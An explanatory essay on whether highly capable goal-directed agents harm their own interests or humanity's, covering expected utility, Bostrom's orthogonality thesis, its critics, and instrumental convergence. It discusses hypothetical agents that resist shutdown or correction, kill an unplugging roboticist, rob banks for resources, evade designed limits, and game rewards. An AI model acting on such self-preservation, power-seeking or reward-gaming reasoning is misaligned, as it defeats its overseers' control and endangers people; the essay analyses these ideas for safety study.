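# Can highly capable goal-directed agents harm their own interests or humanity's?

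## What would it mean for a capable agent to harm its own interests?

An agent is a system that has goals and beliefs and chooses the actions it expects to serve its goals. A person deciding between the bus and a taxi is an agent. On most accounts, a program that repairs software without step-by-step instruction is one too. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether becoming more capable would make such a system safer, because it can foresee the results of its actions, or also more dangerous to people and perhaps to itself, because it gets better at achieving goals that may be worth very little. Much of the argument goes back to papers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published between 2002 and 2012 about machines that nobody could build at the time. Companies now sell AI agents, but these are far less capable than the ones Bostrom imagined.

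### Agents, goals and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act. Engineers use a less demanding definition. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) counts as an agent anything that acts, observes the effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. The AI agents it describes combine a large language model with a "harness". The model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The harness is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, runs tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in.

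Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on most philosophical theories of desire, an AI agent can have goals. They discuss a program that ran a character in a simulated town. The character's starting description included the aim of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the program had the character visit every resident, invite them, ask what they would like to do there and work the answers into the plan. On a widely held view, an agent desires something if it tends to do whatever would achieve that thing, assuming its beliefs are correct. By that standard, the program desired a party. Philosophers who tie desire to pleasure would disagree, unless the program can feel. The program's behaviour is the same on either view, so the behavioural sense of desire is enough for asking what a capable agent will do.

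An agent may not have the goal its developers intended. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward scores the system's behaviour. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cautions that the trained system may not have adopted that reward as its goal.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example that people want fun and delicious food for their own sake but manufacture plastic only because it is useful.

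Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to given goals, whatever the goals are. In an example from Way's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone who has decided to give up smoking shows this skill by no longer buying cigarettes and by spending less time around smokers. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, regardless of the merit of the ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. The madman is perfectly coherent in pressing the button. Many philosophers would add that rationality requires more than this and that the madman ought not to press it. They may well be right, but the madman would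 be no less dangerous.

Agents are rarely sure what their actions will bring about, and the usual account of how to choose in that case is expected utility theory. The utility of an outcome is a number for how much the agent values it. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, and add up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome given act) × U(outcome)

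The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would rank the outcomes in the same order but should leave the umbrella at home, because taking it would be worth 4 and leaving it 4.4. The right choice therefore depends on how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as on the order of its preferences. Utility in this sense need not be selfish. A parent may prefer dying to letting a child die, and expected utility theory allows for that preference.

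A narrow goal is a final goal that gives weight to one thing and none to most of what people value, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. In the best-known example, from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a machine far more intelligent than any human has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Writers on the subject kept this "paperclip maximiser" as their stock example because, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, the goal seems neither very dangerous nor emotionally charged.

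That story ends in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) and excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, since humanity could eventually recover. It does include some outcomes short of extinction. The 2003 paper also describes one, a "false utopia" that might look desirable now but has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing.

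### Three senses of an agent's interests

An agent's "interests" can mean the fulfilment of its final goal, its survival, or its welfare, if it has any. In humans, harm to one of these usually harms the others. People who wreck their health, for example, tend to die sooner, enjoy their lives less and leave their projects unfinished. There is no guarantee that the three are linked in this way for an arbitrary agent.

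An agent acts against its final goal when it picks a plan that serves the goal worse than another plan open to it. For example, someone who wants to be healthy more than anything else acts against that goal when they light a cigarette out of habit. A fully rational agent with true beliefs would never do this, more or less by definition.

Humans tend to value survival for its own sake, but an artificial agent need not. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a coffee-fetching robot that has no fear of death but still avoids trucks, because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were run over. But if sacrificing itself were the surest way to get the coffee delivered, a robot without a survival instinct might do so more readily than a human would. Bostrom holds that agents that place no final value on survival would still care about it as a means under a fairly wide range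 of conditions, though not all.

It is unclear what survival means for software, because a program can move to another machine or make exact copies of itself. Bostrom suggests that for such agents, continuity of goals might be a key aspect of survival, more than the persistence of any particular body or memory. A paperclip maximiser that starts an exact copy of itself and then deletes the original has lost nothing that its goal gives it reason to protect.

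Welfare is what is good for the agent itself, and philosophers have three main theories of it. Hedonists say that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. Desire theorists say that it goes well to the extent that one gets what one wants. Objective-list theorists say that goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement improve a life even if the person is indifferent to them. If the paperclip maximiser feels nothing, a hedonist will say that it has no welfare to harm. A desire theorist may say that every paperclip makes it better off, so its welfare nearly coincides with achieving its goal.

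Even desire theorists can deny that getting what it wants always makes an agent better off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though nothing about the sound appeals to him. It is hard to believe that each radio he turns on improves his life, so some desire theorists count only desires for things that genuinely attract the agent. A paperclip maximiser might be like this man. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the proposal that attraction is genuine whenever a desire arises in the normal way, by reasoning towards the agent's basic goals, and nearly all of a paperclip maximiser's desires arise that way. They think that some existing AI systems may well have welfare, but do not claim to have shown it. Any claim that an AI agent has reduced its own welfare is therefore much harder to support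 than a claim that it has failed at its goal or ceased to exist.

### A choice between two plans

Suppose that an agent's only final goal is to produce units of something, paperclips for instance, and that the thousandth unit is worth as much to it as the first. It has two plans. Plan A yields 100 units with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, and the agent comes through intact either way. Plan B yields 1,000 units with probability 0.5 and otherwise destroys the agent before it has made anything. Then:

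EU(A) = 0.9 × 100 = 90

EU(B) = 0.5 × 1,000 = 500

An agent that maximises expected utility takes Plan B, even though the plan has an even chance of destroying it. It would act against its goal only by playing safe. Plan B has the higher expected utility as long as its chance of success is above 0.09, so the agent would still take it with only a 0.1 chance of surviving. By the agent's own standards, a failed gamble is a bad result, but it doesn't make the decision a bad one. If the agent enjoys its existence, a hedonist will say that it has risked its welfare for paperclips that would not have made its life any more pleasant.

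The example leaves out what the agent could produce later. If it can keep producing for as long as it survives, it has the same instrumental reason to stay in existence that the coffee robot had. Suppose a surviving agent can expect to make V more units later. Plan A is then worth 90 + V, and Plan B is worth 500 + 0.5V, because the agent has only a 50% chance of surviving to make them. Plan B is better only if V is less than 820. A maximiser that expects a long and productive future will therefore look cautious, while another with the same goal and skill will look reckless if it expects its makers to switch it off tomorrow.

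The result also depends on how the agent values extra units. If its goal is just to have at least 100 of them, Plan A succeeds with probability 0.9 and Plan B with probability 0.5, so it chooses Plan A. The example also assumes that rationality requires maximising expected utility. This is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rival theories, lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. Some decision theorists would say that an agent can rationally give bad outcomes extra weight and choose Plan A. The example therefore proves only that a rational agent could gamble with its existence, not that every rational agent would.

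### Harm as a means, as a side effect and by mistake

Agents can harm themselves or others in three ways: as a means to a goal, as a side effect of pursuing it, or by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality contains an example of each. A reformer can improve a college's policy only by killing the old don who resists every change, because the college requires unanimity, so the harm is a means. A dentist who pulls a tooth knows that it will hurt, but the pain is a side effect because it doesn't help get the tooth out. Someone who wants a gin and tonic pours from a bottle that actually holds petrol, a mistake they would have avoided by knowing more.

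Greater instrumental rationality helps most in the drinker's case, because an agent that predicts better is less likely to drink petrol by mistake. It also helps with the two plans. If Plan B's true chance of success were 0.05, the plan would be worth only 50 units, and an agent that took the chance to be 0.5 would have given up its existence for less than Plan A offered. A better forecaster would not have done so. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes overall could still make a few very odd ones. Bostrom warned in 2003 that artificial minds might guard easily against some human errors while running a greater risk of others that not even the most hapless human would commit.

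Greater skill doesn't necessarily reduce side effects, because an agent may foresee them and have no reason to avoid them. A more skilful dentist causes less pain only because dentists care about their patients and use anaesthetic. An agent whose goal gives no weight to the patient would have no reason to use it, unless the patient's pain interfered with the work. More skill also lets an agent work on a larger scale, which may increase the side effects.

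When harm is a means to an agent's goal, greater skill can make harm more or less likely. A better planner may find a harmful route that a worse one would miss, or it may find a way to win the don over without killing him. Its choice depends on how each route affects its goal, and a narrow goal may give no weight to the don's life.

Some of the recent literature on AI safety draws a similar line. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls it a "mistake" when an AI system causes harm without realising it, "misalignment" when the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and "misuse" when a user deliberately has the system cause harm. Others use "misalignment" more broadly, for any mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. The paper judges severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely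 than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups unreliable performance and loss of control together as "malfunctions". That is reasonable for a survey of risks, but unreliable performance should become less of a problem as systems become more competent, while loss of control may not.

The same event can also be one party's mistake and another's side effect. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, people tell a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The makers made a mistake by giving the machine a goal they would never have endorsed had they thought it through. The machine made no error in pursuing that goal, so more skill on its part would not have helped.

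Cases like these suggest both that a smarter agent makes fewer ruinous mistakes and that it pursues a bad goal more effectively. These intuitions could both be true, since they concern different harms. They conflict only over whether a gain in capability is good on balance, which depends on how much of the danger comes from error, how much comes from the agent's goals, and whether greater intelligence changes those goals. The second intuition would be much weaker if any agent clever enough to take the solar system apart for a calculation would inevitably see that the calculation is not worth it. Bostrom thinks there is no such guarantee. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

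## Can a highly capable agent keep a narrow goal?

The orthogonality thesis gets its name from the axes of a graph. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, so that an agent's place on one doesn't fix its place on the other. If intelligence is the horizontal axis and goals are the vertical axis, nearly every point describes an agent that could exist. One point describes a program that plays mediocre chess, and another describes a paperclip maximiser that can outwit all of humanity.

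The orthogonality thesis covers only "more or less" any combination of intelligence and goal, which allows for some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the thesis false if taken literally. No agent, for instance, could work effectively towards a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore excludes goals that are too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. These exceptions don't affect the goal of making paperclips, which is simple and has nothing to do with the agent's intelligence.

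### Why intelligence and goals might come apart

Bostrom's basic argument is that an agent can search for the best plan for any goal. In expected utility theory, for example, one can change the utilities without changing the method of calculation. Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true of an agent built around an explicit table of utilities, because its designers could put in different numbers. But humans and many AI systems don't work that way, so he looks for arguments that cover them too.

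A sufficiently intelligent agent might come to believe that making paperclips is pointless, but that belief alone would not make it stop if David Hume was right that action also requires a desire. Many philosophers think Hume was wrong, and Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true even if he was. The agent might have desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs supply. It might be highly intelligent without having the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires, although it still steers effectively towards a given outcome.

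Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning, for example at scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if every fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and obey them, an agent could be a brilliant planner and lack the faculty needed to do so. This defence makes the thesis easier to accept, but it also narrows it to a claim about skill at prediction and planning, which even someone who thinks that wisdom and goodness go together can accept.

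Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines asking such an agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. If no capable machine could have goal G, then even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a strong motive, vast resources and a million years to work on the problem. A society can itself be seen as a kind of agent, so a rich society that badly wanted to achieve G would also be unable to achieve it. This is very hard to believe when G is making paperclips, because a country whose survival depended on making paperclips would make an enormous number of them.

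He adds an argument about "oracles", superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the consequences of actions. Anyone who had an oracle could connect it to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal was to make paperclips. The AI would use the oracle to find which of its options led to the most paperclips, then choose that one. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks such a maximiser is impossible must also think that an oracle is impossible. The argument assumes that the oracle would answer truthfully, but one with moral scruples might refuse or lie.

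### Possible, likely and lasting

These arguments concern which minds could exist. They do not settle whether AI developers are likely to build a capable agent with a narrow goal, or whether the goal would last once the agent began to reflect on it or improve itself. Bostrom says that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a modest lesson from the thesis: training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is a reason for caution, but we can infer little from it about how probable a disastrous goal is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) doubts that training would produce such a goal, because no AI system is known to have learned a goal nearly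 as far from the intended one as a disaster would require.

Some people reject orthogonality and expect all superintelligent systems to end up with one of a few goals. To challenge this, Armstrong quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also observes that this convergence would have to happen even when designers were trying to prevent it. If designers miss the goal they aim at, it is unclear why their errors should all lead to the same few goals rather than a wider variety. He finds it more plausible that some large categories of goals are impossible for any superintelligence humans could build. That would refute the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what people can build, though they might still be able to build a system whose goal is to make paperclips.

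The usual argument that a narrow goal would last is that an agent has to judge any proposed change to its goal by the goal it has now. A paperclip maximiser that became a conservationist would make fewer paperclips, so by its present standards the change is bad. There are exceptions, such as when an agent agrees to change its goal as part of a bargain with a more powerful agent. But the argument assumes that the agent has a definite final goal by which it judges everything else, and most of the serious objections challenge that assumption.

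### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from AI as follows:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and humans would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

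They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence. A superintelligence in this sense is like a human mind but much better in virtually every domain, which is why nobody could control it. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without reflecting on the goal itself. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

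If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks false. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised ones. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that other things matter too, and an intellect far superior to ours should be able to do the same.

Suppose instead that both are about instrumental intelligence. Computers already play chess and Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody. A chess program deals only with its board of 64 squares. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realise, for example, that it needs a power supply, or that it would be safest to kill everyone who might beat it. But Müller and Cannon consider the ability to take in a wider picture a mark of general intelligence. An adult uses this ability when they let a small child win at chess, because they see that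 the point is for both to enjoy the game. If a machine can think beyond the game to its power supply, it is unclear why it could not also consider whether winning is worth killing for.

They illustrate the problem with "AlphaGo+++", an imaginary and massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On their reading, the standard argument requires some thoughts to be accessible to this system and others not. Their lists include these:

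| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose. | It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery. |
| If someone turns me off, I can't win. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| Dominating the world would improve my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| Killing all humans would improve my chances, so I should do it. | Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility. |
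| | Some things matter more than my winning at Go. |

Müller and Cannon find the line between the two columns arbitrary. They conclude that no single notion of intelligence is both general enough to make AI an existential risk and instrumental enough to keep it from reflecting on ethics. A defender of the risk argument could reply that no goal is really better than any other, or that a machine might have moral insight but no moral motivation, but Müller and Cannon think either claim would need a separate argument. They still think highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They also allow that they may have made a mistake, or that there is a better argument for existential risk.

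### Understanding ethics without caring about it

Häggström (2021) replies to Müller and Cannon's dilemma in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He distinguishes between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go player could consider everything in the right-hand column. Whether it would accept that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "utility" means. If it means winning at Go, the claim is false, because other things being equal the killings don't change the number of wins. Greater intelligence would therefore make the agent less likely to believe it. If the claim means that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, the agent could agree without changing its behaviour, because it doesn't care about that balance.

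In an online discussion of the paper *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a co-author wrote that on the two authors' interpretation, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis means that an agent cannot even consider whether a world full of pleasure is better than a world full of pain. A critic replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. The critic's reading of Bostrom seems right, because his thesis is about what agents pursue, not what they can think. Some of the thoughts that the co-author's interpretation rules out would even be useful to a ruthless agent, since a machine that could not foresee that conquest causes suffering would be badly prepared for resistance.

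Another participant asked readers to imagine being in AlphaGo+++'s position. You learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison, and that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation. Somewhere in the simulation is a Go board. If white wins, your loved ones go free, and if black wins, they will be tortured forever. You would bribe or rob the characters without hesitation, and you would not stop the game just because one of them told you that some things matter more than Go. Your moral understanding would still be intact. The case shows how one overriding aim can make a wide-ranging intelligence look obsessive, though the parallel is imperfect because you would be acting out of concern for real people.

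Häggström also explains why reflection might not change a narrow goal. If a paperclip maximiser were prompted to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would need some criterion of "better", and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a brilliant machine could not move beyond this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until a worthier goal appeared. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of that kind.

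Dung makes much the same distinction in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (*Analysis*). A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and have no motive to act on them. But humans do seem to revise their final goals, as Müller and Cannon say, and Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might differ. Perhaps the human counterparts of a machine's final goal are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. Or perhaps reasoning shapes human goals but not those of an AI system. The comparison with drives is not very convincing, since hunger strikers override one of them on principle. Häggström's explanation is better. People often don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try out different ones. An agent with several conflicting aims can reflect on them by weighing one against another, which an agent with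 one clear aim cannot do.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples fits this account. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks more flexibly but never asks whether the war is worth winning, and could still be a very dangerous opponent.

Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation therefore fails. The standard argument can use instrumental intelligence in both premises, provided that this intelligence covers science, politics and human psychology as well as board games. To block the argument, they would also need to assume that good enough reasoning moves an agent towards better goals even when nothing it already wants favours the change. Häggström and Dung need an assumption too, namely that an agent with such broad abilities could have a definite final goal that determines what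 counts as "better". In the online discussion, a critic offered a computable variant of AIXI as proof that it could. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so it can't show that an agent would keep its goal after such reasoning. That is fair, although the example does suggest that an agent with unlimited computing power could be extremely capable without ever questioning its goal.

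### If there are objective moral truths

Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, might supply the premise that Müller and Cannon need. Häggström notes that realism alone would not be enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls these three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he doubts that they all hold. If they did, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would give up paperclips, whatever its designers wanted.

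Moral realism and internalism are both fairly popular among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. Internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% would hold both views. The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

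Dung argues that even this combination would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of moral philosophy could always give the right answer about what one ought to do and feel no inclination to do it. Strict internalists allow that such a person could exist but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. A realist could insist that the machine lacks some moral understanding and so is not truly superintelligent, but withholding the word "superintelligent" would not make the machine any less powerful.

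If the moral-realist objection succeeded, it would refute the orthogonality thesis for the most intelligent agents, but human survival would still depend on what morality requires. Häggström cites an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximised. A perfectly moral machine would then have reason to convert matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be poor candidates. Human survival would also depend on how soon the machine recognised what matters. A participant in the discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper imagined a machine that destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then notices that Go doesn't matter.

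A milder objection does not require every superintelligence to be moral. As Dung reports, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may be closely linked to learning to respond to relevant features in general. He draws partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If Railton is right, paperclip maximisers could exist, but agents that become highly intelligent in the ordinary way would tend not to be like that. Dung again answers that an agent can have moral ability without moral motivation. That answer is weaker here, because being "responsive" to another person's pain may include being moved by it.

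Dung's better evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have circled endlessly to collect points instead of playing as intended, so high skill in a game evidently doesn't require a sensible objective. But a trained system's goal may differ from its reward. Dung also leaves open whether training on just any reward could produce broad real-world competence, and whether the point extends to other training methods.

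### Would learning or competition wear a narrow goal away?

Two works from 2026 accept that strange minds are possible in principle but deny that a real superintelligence would be a single-minded maximiser. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that knowledge and values evolved together. A berry's bitter taste, for example, warns an animal of poison and makes it spit the berry out. In his view, values also direct an agent's attention, and no agent can do without such a filter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces some 4 × 10^88 possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world is far less tidy, so a machine that tried to work out everything that might obstruct paperclip production, from hurricanes to nesting birds, would never finish.

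According to Heylighen, large language models avoid this problem because they produce plausible continuations of text and learn what is plausible from human writing, so they acquire human values along with human knowledge. On this view, a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material. If the whole argument succeeded, it would show that rigid maximisers are bound to be incompetent and that capable systems trained on human text will share many human values.

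Heylighen's argument about rigid maximisers is hard to accept because chess is a counterexample. No program examines 10^88 games, yet chess programs with the single aim of winning beat every human player. They can recognise which positions tend to lead to a win, and this ability serves the goal of winning without competing with it. A paperclip maximiser might similarly learn which obstacles usually matter. Heylighen's point about language models is more plausible, since they certainly absorb a great deal of moral understanding from text, though they may not act on it.

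*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, argues from competition instead. It builds on Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis*, which argues that an agent's beliefs and values do not separate cleanly, so some of its values shift as its thinking improves. The later essay claims that the shift is toward valuing intelligence for its own sake. "Paperclip" is a human concept for bits of bent wire, so a machine that pursues paperclips must keep working out what counts as one as it revises its physics. It must also keep treating paperclips as its final goal after realising that the goal was an accident of training. Rivals that value intelligence itself have neither burden and should win over time. The essay's human precedent is the urge to explore the next valley, which grew into a desire to map the cosmos.

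The argument is weakest on how much a narrow goal would handicap an agent. A paperclip maximiser could pursue intelligence and resources for as long as it had rivals, and make paperclips later. The essay accepts this but argues that selection will still favour agents whose motives hold up better under reflection. But selection acts only on differences in behaviour, so a maximiser that behaves almost exactly like its rivals could keep its narrow goal with very little disadvantage. One commenter also doubted that the most intelligent competitors would win, since ants are very successful without being clever.

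The essay identifies its hardest case as an agent with a foolish goal that defeats everyone else before selection has had time to work. It answers that even a sole ruler would have to keep repairing itself, watching for new threats and policing its descendants, all of which takes intelligence. That may be true, but with no rivals left, the ruler could spend its surplus resources on a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, without being outcompeted. The essay names findings that would count against its argument, such as evidence that increasingly capable systems preserve their literal training targets, but reports no experiments either way.

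If the selection argument succeeded, a universe full of paperclips would be unlikely. The winners would probably be agents that want ever more intelligence, and according to the essay there is no reason to expect them to be kind to humans. The argument also wouldn't rule out serious harm along the way. The essay warns that a cruder system with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money could cause enormous failures before it ever reflected on its goal.

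## How could a goal as harmless as making paperclips lead to human extinction?

Even if a highly capable agent can keep a narrow goal, it does not follow that the agent would kill anyone. People have made paperclips for more than a century without doing much harm. In 2003 Bostrom told the story of the paperclip maximiser in little more than a sentence and left several of its assumptions unstated. With those added, the argument goes roughly like this:

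1. The agent's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and no number is enough.
2. It gives no weight to anything else, including human life.
3. Humans are an obstacle to making more paperclips, or their bodies and the things they live on are useful material.
4. The agent is capable enough to overcome human resistance.
5. Nobody switches it off or changes its goal in time.
6. Therefore, it wipes out humanity.

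The argument makes assumptions about the agent's values (it wants paperclips without limit and cares about nothing else), its capability (it can defeat us) and its situation (humans are in its way, and nobody stops it in time). It also assumes that the agent chooses whichever plan has the highest expected number of paperclips.

If the goal had a limit, the agent would not need the whole planet as raw material, but it might still have other reasons to interfere with people.

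The assumption that the agent cares about nothing except paperclips matters. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, supposes that an unopposed maximiser could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading through space. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10^27 grams, so at a gram per paperclip it would supply less than one part in 10^27 of them. An agent that cared even a little about people might therefore leave us the planet, depending on how it compared people with paperclips. If it added their values together, it would spare the Earth only if each of eight billion people were worth at least about 7.5 × 10^17 paperclips to it.

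The land and energy that people use are worth more to a paperclip maximiser than their bodies, which each contain only about four grams of iron. People might also fight back. Bostrom writes in his 2012 paper that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Either would give the agent a reason to harm us. It would have no reason if neither were true, for example because it worked in a distant solar system that nobody could reach.

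A paperclip maximiser with the abilities of an ordinary factory manager would lose a fight with the rest of humanity, and if it reasoned well it would not start one. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to be unrivalled because it would plan better than anyone and could invent new technology, perhaps including weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power.

Finally, the extinction scenario assumes that people don't notice the problem while they can still switch the agent off. The other assumptions make this one more likely, because a capable agent with such a goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

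### The chess robot and the convergent goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Like the coffee robot, it has a reason to stay in working order. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would want more efficient algorithms as soon as possible, because it would benefit from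 them for the rest of its existence. It would also resist being made to enjoy checkers, since it would then play less chess.

Designers could try to forbid some of this behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro considers giving a system a revulsion against changing its own code. He expects a clever system would look for a way around the revulsion, perhaps by building another program to do the work.

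Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects, much as Müller and Cannon do, that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves its designers let it search. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro stipulates that his robot cares about winning actual games and can reason about the world in which they take place. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic. The logic is simple, but it is doubtful whether anyone would build a system with that kind of goal.

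Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns without any drive to do so. He instead lists five instrumental goals that would help with a wide range of final goals:

- staying in existence
- keeping one's present final goals
- becoming more intelligent and better informed
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

He qualifies most of these. For instance, intelligence is worth having only if its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it needs less once it stops moving.

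Bostrom thinks that an agent without rivals would still have reason to seek vast resources, even though it would have no one to impress, which is often why people pile up wealth. Once an agent can build a space probe that makes copies of itself, it can settle much of the observable universe with one successful launch. Expansion would then be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use them to defend the planet. But agents that lack such technology, or that face equally strong competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile.

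These are claims about what usually helps, and later authors have tried to prove theorems about how generally they hold. Arbital stresses that they allow exceptions. A chess program usually protects its pawns, but it will sacrifice one if that makes checkmate more likely. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an agent whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, which would not try to acquire more. All five goals would help a paperclip maximiser, however, which is why it would compete with people for resources and resist correction.

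### Indifference and the King Midas problem

In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say the issue is "not malice, but indifference". They don't expect a real superintelligence to want only paperclips. They imagine one that cares about perhaps thousands or millions of strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's humans happy, alive and free. It would have another reason to act against us, because people who had built one superintelligence might build a second that competed with it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

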